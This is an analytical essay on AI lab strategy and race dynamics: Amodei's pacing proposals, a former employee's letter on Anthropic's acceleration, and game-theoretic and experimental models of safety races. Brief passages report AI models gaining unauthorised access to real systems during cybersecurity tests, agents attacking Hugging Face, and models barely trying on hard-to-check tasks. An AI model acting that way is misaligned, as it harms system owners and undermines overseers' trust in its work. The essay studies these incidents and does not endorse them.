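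Leike and Hubinger both favour building a trustworthy AI that is as good as people at alignment research and having it work out how to align a superintelligence. If this works, careful execution would be enough, because the lab would only have to align a system that its staff still understand.

Some evidence suggests this could work. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), researchers had Claude train models, without human direction, to do better on public benchmarks for ten kinds of failure, such as violating people's privacy. Taking one failure at a time, Claude searched the literature and proposed methods and training data. It found fixes for all ten that raised benchmark scores without making the models less capable.

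However, people already know how to measure these failures, and the undiscovered part of alignment is mostly about failures they don't know how to measure. According to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, models seem to barely try on tasks whose results are very hard to check, especially conceptual work. Hubinger points out that a lab in a race may not have time to let its automated researcher finish. Carlsmith sums up the best plan he knows of as "either get lucky, or to get the AIs to solve the problem for us", and he doesn't think any company's plan is adequate.

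Anthropic's own accidents give some support to each side. In July 2026 it reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests and reached the internet through a misconfiguration in an outside firm's test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security, which better execution could have prevented, and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier reports on its models. A company with a relatively strong safety culture had therefore noticed and disclosed these problems but had not eliminated them.

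### How small the risk can get

Amodei argues that the chance of an AI disaster depends on people's choices and is not a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. Whether somebody can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". But these examples show only that choices can raise or lower the risk, not how low it can go. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts his optimism instead of arguing for it.

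In the September essay, Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone in a significant way. Studying them for alignment would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models can misbehave in ways that make them a "gold mine" of insight. If researchers had an extra year or two to work on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk, so Amodei wants more time as well as careful work.

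The AI Futures Project thinks that a slowdown of a year or two is far too short. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because researchers are not close to knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent AI, even if AI speeds up their work. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so a long enough slowdown probably requires an international agreement. The group reads Amodei as implying that a slowdown within the United States would be enough. It concedes that he doesn't say so, and the third step of his September plan was coordination with authoritarian governments.

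Amodei and the AI Futures Project also disagree about whether to pause AI development. Amodei considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people could not build it safely. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and would then try very hard to negotiate. It would resume only if the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing to them.

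The group's forecasts show how far apart the two positions are. Amodei has proposed a law under which a lab would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build later ones. On generous assumptions, the group estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates are medians with wide uncertainty. Five months is less than half of the year that Amodei thinks would help, although his other proposals could add to the delay.

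Anthropic has said it will try its own 14-day wait. In the same forecasts, the gain is about two weeks for the first milestone and four for the second if the wait applies throughout takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to surpassing human experts in every field. The group welcomes the experiment anyway, partly because it gives people practice with the technique. A lab that has tried the wait can tell lawmakers what it lost by waiting and what went wrong, and that example could be useful even if nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence.

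## The view that a safety-minded lab speeds up the race

A lab's safety culture might also do harm by making the lab race harder. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), former employee Shaya Zarkesh argues that this has happened at Anthropic. Zarkesh joined in October 2024 to train models to operate computers, later led an internal research infrastructure team, and left about three months before publishing the letter in November. One reason for leaving was that Zarkesh no longer felt confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better off.

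In the letter, Zarkesh credits the founders with a sincere premise, the staff with altruism and Amodei with an immense care for the world, and accuses no one of hypocrisy. Zarkesh thinks the trouble lies in what such people conclude about their competitors.

### How staying ahead becomes a duty

If Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, then keeping it ahead looks like the altruistic thing to do. A safety measure that costs the company ground now has a moral price as well as a commercial one, and dropping the measure becomes easier to justify. Zarkesh was disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that risked Anthropic falling behind. One example in the letter is the company's removal of its commitment to pause by itself under certain conditions. Another is its reversal of a plan to stop offering zero data retention, an arrangement under which it keeps no record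 of what business customers send to its models. (Such records presumably make misuse easier to spot.)

A lab's opinion of its rivals can decide whether it adopts a safety measure. Suppose, hypothetically, that a lab puts the chance of a catastrophe at 15% if it builds superintelligence first and 30% if a rival does, and thinks it has a 50% chance of being first. The total risk is 22.5%. A new safety measure would cut the lab's own risk to 13%, but the delay would lower its chance of being first to 40%. The total risk would rise to 0.4 × 13% + 0.6 × 30%, or 23.2%, so a lab that cares only about the total risk would reject the measure. If the lab put its rivals' risk at 20% instead, the same measure would lower the total from 17.5% to 17.2%, and the lab would adopt it.

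A rival that thinks just as badly of the first lab will reject the same measure for the same reason. If the two labs are in fact equally careful, both could have adopted it without either falling behind, and the risk would have been 13% whichever won. This can happen to selfish leaders, as in the earlier example of four labs that skip their tests, but also to altruists who distrust one another.

Zarkesh thinks the distrust then sustains itself. The more charitably Anthropic views its competitors, the harder it is to justify its own speed on safety grounds, so the company has a reason to keep thinking badly of them, especially OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees also have a personal reason, because people who think of themselves as altruists find it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work may do harm. Zarkesh did not realize how much this bias affected their own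 thinking until after leaving.

Zarkesh thinks dogmatic and hawkish attitudes to competitors and to China have hampered cooperation, both within the United States and between countries. In *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, a critic had already described encouraging the West to race as part of Anthropic's strategy. The labs now have to agree on how to slow frontier development, and Zarkesh sees OpenAI's recent decision to publish closely guarded figures on how well its base models predict text as a conciliatory gesture. But Zarkesh concedes that OpenAI may expect a speed limit based on those figures to favour it. Almost any mechanism will face reasonable objections, and even Anthropic may find it hard to tell whether its own are about safety or its competitive position.

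This is also a problem for the race to the top. According to EconoTimes' summary of the letter, *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026), a lab that demonstrates high standards may have little effect on competitors if the labs lack trust and communication.

Anthropic's distrust of OpenAI suits the company, but it can still be correct. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Coxon, who thought neither company responsible, saw a clear difference between their cultures. Still, some of OpenAI's leaders now sound a good deal like Anthropic's. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's Pachocki called racing towards recursive self-improvement risky and favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules. Zarkesh writes that competitors coming to share Anthropic's concerns made it harder to dismiss the possibility that Anthropic was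 doing harm. But making a public statement is much easier than slowing down, so Anthropic has some reason to wait and see what OpenAI does.

In June, the technology analyst Ben Thompson described a similar habit of mind in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*. He sympathised with cynics who see the company's warnings as marketing. Anthropic had withheld Mythos, then two months later released Fable, a version of the same model with guardrails. But Thompson concluded that the company means what it says. In a passage that White reposted in *Activity tagged "Anthropic"*, he wrote that Anthropic really believes nobody else is concerned enough about superintelligence, and that this belief "excuses decision after decision".

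### What the belief would oblige a lab to do

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he asks what follows if Anthropic's leaders are right about themselves. He says he has no confident answer to whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone's life because you think you can do it more safely than the competition. But he is confident that anyone who does so takes on a greater responsibility to do everything in their power to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

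Soares thinks Anthropic falls short of this, partly because of how Amodei talks in public. In September the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject to Coxon's resignation and insisted that Coxon had not mainly been expressing concerns about Anthropic, a claim Coxon disavowed almost immediately. The closest Amodei came to answering was to say that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". A lab that excuses its racing by saying it can't stop the race alone needs voters and lawmakers to be alarmed enough to stop it, and an answer like this reassures them.

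One interview is weak evidence about a company's whole conduct. In the same month, Amodei published an essay calling for the frontier to slow down, which is clearly an attempt to change the circumstances. Perhaps no company with customers and investors could meet the standard of doing "everything in your power". But Soares derives that standard from Anthropic's leaders' own account of the danger, so it isn't enough to reply that other companies do less.

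### From holding back to leading

Zarkesh says Anthropic's strategy changed in stages. At first the company was unsure whether to do capabilities research, work that makes models better at tasks in general. Then it meant to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. Eventually it came to see pushing towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. The company's statements support some of this history.

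By March 2023, when Anthropic published its core views, any early doubt about capabilities research was no longer visible. The company listed capabilities as one of its three types of research and noted that members of its founding team, then at OpenAI, had led the training of GPT-3. It said it worked with large models because some dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models.

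The same document supports the next stage fairly well. Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude only once the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller. Amodei later called the decision "very commercially expensive". According to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), he had worried that a release would set off an arms race.

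Anthropic described a balancing act in that document and did not promise to stay behind its rivals. It wrote that it must make every effort to keep safety research from accelerating the deployment of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems far behind the frontier.

Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, came away from talking to Amodei believing that Anthropic was committed to not meaningfully advancing the frontier with a launch. The writer Gwern Branwen got a similar impression from a conversation with Amodei in October 2022. As he recalled it, Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for research, release only its second-best to the public, and wait for another lab to move before catching up. Claude 1 and Claude 2, which were weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4, fit that description. But in March 2024 Anthropic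 released Claude 3, advertising "new industry benchmarks" and a top model, Opus, that outperformed its peers on most common tests. An Anthropic employee remembered the release strategy as much vaguer, more a matter of thinking carefully about when to release.

The critics relied mainly on recollections of private conversations, which suggest that Anthropic's intention changed but don't establish that it broke a commitment. By Amodei's own account of 2022, he thought a release could start a dangerous race and was willing to lose money to avoid it. In 2024 the company was advertising that it had beaten its competitors. It also benefited from the earlier impression that it would hold back, which was part of why some people trusted it.

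The argument for being at the frontier has also grown stronger over time. In 2023 Anthropic needed to avoid being *far behind*, which a lab in second or third place could manage. It has since described its position as a "calculated bet" that safety-focused labs should be at the frontier instead of ceding that ground, according to text reposted by the online commenter kouteiheika. By 2026 the claim in an Anthropic comment was that safety was impossible from second place. The reason for leading had shifted from studying dangerous models to influencing everyone else, and a lab can always use more influence.

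Zarkesh's claim that Anthropic came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable is harder to check. In its June 2026 report on the subject, Anthropic said it was willing to slow down if others verifiably did the same. The claim therefore rests mostly on what Zarkesh saw inside the company, although Anthropic's heavy use of Claude to develop AI is consistent with it.

### Whether others would have moved as fast anyway

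Anthropic's decision in 2022 to hold Claude back is the closest thing to an experiment on this question. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later, at the end of November, and the race began anyway. If Anthropic had released Claude that summer, the race might have started a few months sooner. This suggests that one lab's launch can determine when a race starts, but that withholding a model delays it only a little when several labs are close together.

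The size of a lab's lead limits how much it directly speeds up the race. If Anthropic were two months ahead of the next lab and vanished, with nothing else changing, the world would reach each new level of capability about two months later. The indirect effect could be larger. If competition from Anthropic had made the other labs work 10% faster for three years, the same progress would have taken them three to four months longer without it, for a total delay of five or six months. That is slightly more time than the AI Futures Project expects the world to gain from Amodei's proposed law, at least on the way to automating nearly all white-collar work.

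The 10% figure is invented, and nobody knows the real one. Zarkesh believes Anthropic has pressured OpenAI and Google to focus solely on recursive self-improvement. This view deserves some weight, because Zarkesh has spent much of the time since leaving talking with people in the industry, including employees of other labs. But those labs also put pressure on one another. OpenAI declared a "code red" in December 2025 because Google was catching up. With Google, xAI and Meta in the market, OpenAI would have had reasons to hurry even if Anthropic had stayed small.

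A defence of the Claude 3 release, *Anthropic AI made the right call*, goes further and suggests that another strong competitor might slow the race. A company with a monopoly on the best version of a world-changing technology could charge what it liked, and investors would fund it heavily. If several companies have comparable products, investors split their money because they don't know which will win, and competition lowers the profits they can expect. Others replied at the time that OpenAI might respond to a rival by moving staff and computing power from other projects to its main models. The defence looks weaker now, because the scale of Anthropic's own fundraising suggests that investors who are unsure which lab will win are willing to fund several.

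Zarkesh also blames Anthropic for speeding up China's AI progress through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic does not sell to companies based in China, so any such help is against its wishes. Chinese labs could also learn from OpenAI's or Google's models, so Anthropic speeds them up only to the extent that Claude is better to learn from than the next best model. That advantage may be large in areas where Claude is well ahead and close to nothing elsewhere.

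The timing of the acceleration also matters. If Amodei is right that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, a month of acceleration then did less harm than a month does now, when the models are worth studying. In that case, Anthropic's use of Claude to build its successors is a more serious matter than the release of Claude 3.

### Amodei's answer to Nathan Calvin

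Calvin complained about nine things Anthropic had done in the past year, in effect asking what kind of company it was, and Amodei answered in October 2026. Four of the nine, as Mowshowitz lists them, concern speed: a team to design the company's own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing, Claude leading 26% of AI development tasks, and heavy use of computing power to accelerate AI research. Others concern its safety policy and its dealings with lawmakers, including a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration, not misaligned goals, for incidents in which Claude attacked real systems. Anthropic later walked the letter back.

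Amodei thanked Calvin and agreed that some of these were mistakes. He treated the four items about speed as ordinary business from before his call to pace the frontier, and defended the policy changes as necessary flexibility. He wrote that much of what Calvin disliked followed from the race to the top, Anthropic's strategy for many years. He then listed actions that had been good for safety and commercially costly, and said that they "far outweigh" Calvin's. He wrote that Anthropic had helped pass SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, when supporting regulation was politically dangerous, and had argued for a stronger version. It had also put strict biological safeguards on its models, delayed Mythos, supported export controls and contributed 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

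The list of Anthropic's sacrifices is a good answer to the charge that the company cares only about money, but a weaker answer to the charge that it speeds up the race. Mowshowitz accepts that the sacrifices were substantial, although he thinks other considerations left the company little choice in several cases. But how much Anthropic gives up by an action is a poor guide to how much the world benefits. Anyone who calls chips, computing deals and automated research ordinary business also accepts that a frontier lab's ordinary business consists largely of going faster. Amodei argues that Anthropic's influence justifies the added speed, and a list of sacrifices can't show that it does.

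Zarkesh gives Anthropic credit for most of the same things. The letter praises its precedents on safety and transparency, its published alignment research and its work on regulation. It also praises the recent decisions to embed outside evaluators, delay the next pretraining run and move a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety. Zarkesh and Amodei differ mainly on how much the company has accelerated the field and hindered cooperation, and neither has measured these effects.

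Measuring Anthropic's effect on the race would mean describing a world without Anthropic. Its founders might have stayed at OpenAI and made it more cautious, or they could have made it faster, since they had already led the training of GPT-3. Its investors might have backed a less careful start-up.

Zarkesh does not ask Anthropic to close, and argues in the letter that the company is in an extraordinary position to do good and that its case for existing no longer has to depend on thinking badly of its competitors. The talks about pacing will give some indication of whether Zarkesh is right about Anthropic's incentives, since any mechanism will favour some labs over others. If Anthropic supported one that made it lose ground to OpenAI, that would be evidence against the idea that its culture makes it unable to accept falling behind.

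## What models of AI races say about one cautious developer

Researchers can't rerun the AI race without Anthropic, but they can model it. They specify what each lab wants and what it can do, then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no lab would gain by departing alone. They then change something about one lab and solve the model again. The results depend heavily on the assumptions. Most of these models give every lab the same values, so anyone studying a lab that cares more about safety than its rivals has to modify the model to include one.

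### The leader's safety depends on the runner-up

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

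A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins without causing a disaster, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team wins without causing a disaster, each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much it minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, so winning is worth almost s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team therefore stays behind as long as s − Δ is no more than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1.

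For example, suppose the leader's capability is 1.5, the second team's is 1.1 and the enmity is 0.8. The leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity (0.4/0.8), or 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. To win, the second team would have to cut its safety to just under 0.1. Winning that way would be worth about 0.1 to it, the same as losing (0.2 × 0.5). If the lead were only 0.2, the leader's safety would fall to 0.25.

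Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity and mentioned differing enmities only in a footnote, as a possible refinement. But their derivation still works for two teams with different enmities, because it uses only the second team's. If the leader stopped caring whether it lost, it would still choose a safety level of 0.5, since its greater capability lets it win with more safety than its rival would use. If the second team's enmity fell to 0.4, the leader could choose complete safety and still win. In this model, a runner-up that cares more about avoiding disaster than about winning does more good than a leader with the same values, which is roughly the reverse of what Amodei thinks about Anthropic.

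The leader in the example can change the result by publicly committing to complete safety, whatever the second team does. Its score then falls to 0.5, and the second team wins with safety of just under 0.6. The chance of disaster drops from 50% to about 40%, even though the more careful team has lost. The leader would prefer this outcome only if its enmity were below about 0.17, so its values do affect the result here.

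Insisting on complete safety backfires if the leader is far enough ahead. With a lead of 0.6, the leader would otherwise have won with a safety level of 0.75. If it insists on complete safety, the second team wins with a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster rises from 25% to 60%. Complete safety increases the risk whenever the lead exceeds e/(1 + e), or about 0.44 here. In this model, Anthropic's warning that a lone slowdown could help the least cautious developers is therefore right only when the lead is above that threshold.

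Promising to share the winnings works better for the leader. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added to the model a pledge that the winner will give part of its profits to good causes. Losing is then less bad, because some of the prize goes to things the loser also values. Suppose both teams pledge half the prize, and each minds a rival's donations only a quarter as much as it minds the rival keeping the money. In the first example, the leader's safety then rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If only the leader makes the pledge, its safety rises to 0.8, and it is still better off than before. But the second team has to believe the pledge, and Bova and colleagues warn that a company with extremely large profits may have the power to escape it.

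Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing teams' capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if no team knows any capability, including its own, and 67% if every team knows them all. A leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts its safety further. With five teams that know every capability, the chance is 83%.

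### One lab slows down and two keep racing

The teams in that model choose once, and its numbers have no units. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Texas A&M economist Gan (2026) models three labs going through takeoff, with time in months and risk in percentages. Each lab divides its computing power among customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research, which always gets 5%. If all three put 50% into capability research, takeoff lasts 18 months and the chance of a catastrophe is 75%.

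In Gan's model, the danger at any moment depends on how capable the models are and how fast they are improving, and it falls as safety knowledge builds up. A slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it spends longer there. Gan adds up the monthly rates of danger to get a cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 1.39 means a 75% probability.

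A catastrophe at any of the three labs wipes out the gains of all three. If no catastrophe happens, each lab keeps a basic value, B, and one of them also wins a commercial prize worth three times B. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee the prize. A one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by about 2.5.

Gan then asks how much another month of delay would have to cut cumulative hazard before a lab would accept it. If all the labs moved together, a cut of 0.0025 would make up for receiving the money a month later. A racing lab would need a cut of 0.083, which is 33 times as much. It bears only a third of the danger its own speed adds, so it needs three times the cut, or 0.0075, to make up for the later money. The other 0.075 makes up for its worse odds of winning the prize.

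Under a common rule that maximises the labs' joint payoff, each would put 0.06% of its computing power into capability research. Takeoff would last 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

If one lab slows to that pace alone, its two rivals slow too, but only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of a catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. The common rule would have cut that chance by 69 points, so Gan calculates that the lab achieves 27% of the rule's gain. Holding back less achieves a similar fraction of a smaller gain. If one lab cuts its research to 10%, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three do the same.

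The 27% is the lab's share of the fall in probability that the common rule would achieve. The lab lowers cumulative hazard, −ln(1 − P), from 1.39 to 0.84, and the common rule would lower it to 0.06, so the lab achieves about 41% of the reduction on that measure. The two figures differ because probability flattens out as it approaches 100%, so the first cut in a very large hazard lowers the probability relatively little.

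If the labs slowed to the common pace one after another and the remaining ones didn't react, each would contribute exactly a third of the achievable cut in hazard. But the probability of a catastrophe would fall from 75% to 61%, then to 39%, then to 6%. The first lab would get credit for 14 points and the last for 34, for the same reduction in hazard.

Probability is the right measure of how much safer the world is if one lab slows and nothing else changes. Hazard is better for comparing what each lab contributes, or for judging a lab's restraint when a law may later slow the others. It also separates the effect of the lab's own slowdown, which accounts for 33 of the 41 percentage points, from that of its rivals' partial slowdown, which accounts for the other 8.

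### When rivals speed up instead

In Gan's model, rivals can also respond to restraint by speeding up. When all the labs are nearly alike, rivals slow down if the prize divided by B is more than N(N − 2), where N is the number of labs, and speed up if it is less. With two labs the threshold is 0, so the rival always slows down. With three it is 3, the ratio Gan chose, so rivals don't respond to a small amount of restraint and slow down only in response to a larger amount. With four labs, the prize would have to be more than 8 times B for rivals to slow down, and with five, more than 15 times.

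This happens because a lab that drops back improves its rivals' odds, which can lead them to slow down or speed up. A lab that already expects a large part of the prize gains proportionately less by improving its odds further, so it can slow down. But in a crowded field, where each lab starts with poor odds, a little extra speed improves the others' odds by more once one competitor has dropped back, so they speed up. If one of the four leading American companies slowed down slightly, the others would speed up unless the prize were very large.

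None of these figures is a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed that racing labs would put 50% of their computing power into research, then chose the strength of the contest to produce that share. If takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest produces it. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%, which is a much smaller fall in percentage points but still a large one in proportion. Each lab in the model also keeps the same research share throughout takeoff, so the model can't represent a lab that pauses for six months and starts again if nobody follows.

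The model's most important limit for studying safety culture is that every lab spends the same 5% on safety, so one lab can be slower than the others but not more careful at the same speed. The labs are also equally dangerous at any given speed, so there is no added danger if another one takes the lead. This assumption leaves out the main reason Anthropic gives for not stopping alone.

In Gan's model, raising the share spent on safety from 5% to 25% at every lab lowers the risk from 75% to only 54%, because the labs also put more into capability research, up to 75% of their computing power. One lab almost stopping its capability research lowers the risk nearly as much. A 25% improvement in the productivity of safety research would lower the risk to 63% if the labs kept to the same speed, but they race faster and it falls only to 66%. Across the cases Gan reports, labs lose between a quarter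 and a third of such gains by racing faster, though better safety methods are still well worth having.

Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six AI and chip companies promised in September 2026 to audit their safety controls. Because the Accord doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, each company gains as much as before from going faster, and Gan concludes that the Accord will not slow the race. If the audits made every lab spend 25% on safety, the risk would still be 54%, compared with 4% for the same safety spending under a common rule. Turning the Accord into law would make the audits compulsory, but each lab would still choose its own speed.

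I would take this as a judgement about speed only.

Gan doesn't model how well audits work, but an audit that caught a dangerous fault before release would reduce the risk without changing any developer's speed.

Besides a common rule, the only thing Gan finds that slows the race is complete openness. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, each lab's research would advance all of them together, and none could get ahead. The labs would then choose the same pace as under a common rule. Gan accepts that real publication falls short of this because it comes late, labs keep some findings private, and foreign rivals read it too.

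### Whether rivals can see a lab stop, and believe it

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Adding firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Beyond a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, and racing at least gives them a chance to win.

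According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, an account of the same paper, a firm that can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously should lead its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. The article adds that a publicly funded project designed to put safety first could make private competitors more cautious. In these models, that project is the closest case to a careful lab joining the race, although a public project doesn't have to satisfy investors.

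In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026) examined what "convincingly" requires, using a model of two firms that can each stop developing for good. A firm that stops no longer adds to the danger but still earns income from what it has already built. A firm with no active rival will stop once another month of work adds more to the risk of disaster than to its profits. For example, it stops if another month would raise profits by 2% and carry a 3% chance of ending them.

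When each firm can immediately see what the other does, the race ends no later than the point where a firm would stop even if its rival already had. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and stop too. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm suspects that the other may keep racing whatever happens, and the outcome depends on how much they trust each other. If they are suspicious enough, they always race to disaster. At middling levels of trust, they may stop immediately or race forever. At high levels, two sensible firms very rarely race forever. This gives some formal support to Zarkesh's complaint that Anthropic's low opinion of its competitors keeps the race going. It also suggests that one lab's culture could matter, because a lab with a reputation for caution is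 easier to believe when it offers to stop.

Learning sooner that a rival has stopped doesn't always help, however. A firm that can confirm this quickly may prefer to wait and stop second. At middling levels of trust, faster detection can therefore rule out the outcome in which both firms stop early, until it becomes fast enough to make that outcome possible again.

A second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that can slow down, pause and resume. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and there is danger only while the more advanced firm's technology is ahead of that research. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing forever is not an equilibrium, but matching the pace of safety research is. At intermediate levels of danger, both are equilibria.

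In one example from the middle range, a firm with a small lead considers slowing to the pace of safety research while its rival catches up. If the rival then slows too, both are safe from then on. If the rival keeps racing, the leader gains only a short period of safety and loses its lead. A leader that expects the rival to keep racing gets a payoff of 0.3396 from slowing and 0.3448 from racing straight away, so it races. The two cases differ only in what the leader expects its rival to do. Even if the rival keeps racing, slowing lowers the leader's payoff by only about 1.5%, so a leader that put even a small value on the extra safety would slow down anyway.

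Secrecy makes this kind of cooperation harder. If a firm can develop a model privately for six months while safety research moves at half speed, it can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival finds out. In the middle range, the firms can keep to the slower pace only if the delay before a rival finds out is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators placed within the companies could shorten it.

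This seems to contradict Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, who found that the race became more dangerous when teams knew about their rivals. But teams in their model choose only once, so they can use that knowledge only to decide how much safety to give up. Firms that choose repeatedly can also use it to reward restraint and respond to cheating. Real labs make many decisions over several years, so a model with repeated choices fits them better, at least until the last few months of a very fast takeoff.

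### Racing with real people

Mathematical models of AI races assume that firms calculate perfectly, which people don't. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up online volunteers and had each play a company in a technology race. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front won 100 units of experimental money, and tied players split it. A player's risk of a setback rose in proportion to how often they chose Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A winner who suffered a setback lost everything.

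Two players who stayed Safe for nine rounds, the average length, would earn 59 units each. If one of them chose Unsafe just once and the other didn't respond, the one who chose Unsafe would win the whole prize and could expect to earn about 103 units in the 60% group and 99 in the 90% group.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. People in the 90% group chose Unsafe about as often as people in the 60% group, and a separate test of risk appetite did not predict people's choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people copied their opponents. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just done so. At that ratio, a player who would choose Unsafe 60% of the time after an Unsafe move would choose it 45% of the time after a Safe one. In the type of analysis they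 had planned beforehand, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

The evidence for the result in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step ahead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, and each step behind raised them by about a third. This effect was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant in a version of the analysis that left out the player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, and those further ahead were more likely to choose it again. The experiment therefore gives fair evidence that people respond to recklessness with recklessness, but rather weak evidence that falling behind makes them reckless.

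The experiment also differs from AI development in an important way, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the worst AI accidents would hurt everybody. The players were also individuals playing for small sums, with no staff, investors or regulators.

Fernández Domingos and Han used an evolutionary model to explain the copying. In the model, players tend to adopt strategies that earn more than their own. One strategy always plays Safe, another always plays Unsafe, and two copy the opponent's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. Against an always-Safe player, both copiers play Safe from the second round on, but an always-Unsafe player keeps playing Unsafe and wins the race. One cautious developer's effect therefore depends on how many of its rivals are copiers.

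An earlier evolutionary model, *To regulate or not* (2019), also makes unsafe developers faster and has them bear the risk themselves. Later work, including *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), allowed participants to differ, and Fernández Domingos and Han cite it among studies finding that such differences can change how common unsafe behaviour is. In models of this kind, caution spreads only if cautious developers do well enough that others want to copy them. That is close to Amodei's reason for wanting a careful company to succeed commercially.

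### Where one lab's values enter

Most of the labs in these models care only about their own payoffs. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms could more easily sustain a joint slowdown if they counted any of the harm to the rest of society. Gan's formulas give an idea of how much a lab would have to care about that harm before it slowed down alone.

The lab that slows to the common pace takes 69 months to get through takeoff, while its rivals take about 20. Its chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1%. Even allowing for the better odds that everyone survives, its expected payoff drops by about a fifth, while each rival's more than doubles. If the lab also valued the world's survival for its own sake, at a little over half of B (the company's value without the prize), slowing would be the better choice. Anyone who takes extinction seriously would value survival at far more than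 that.

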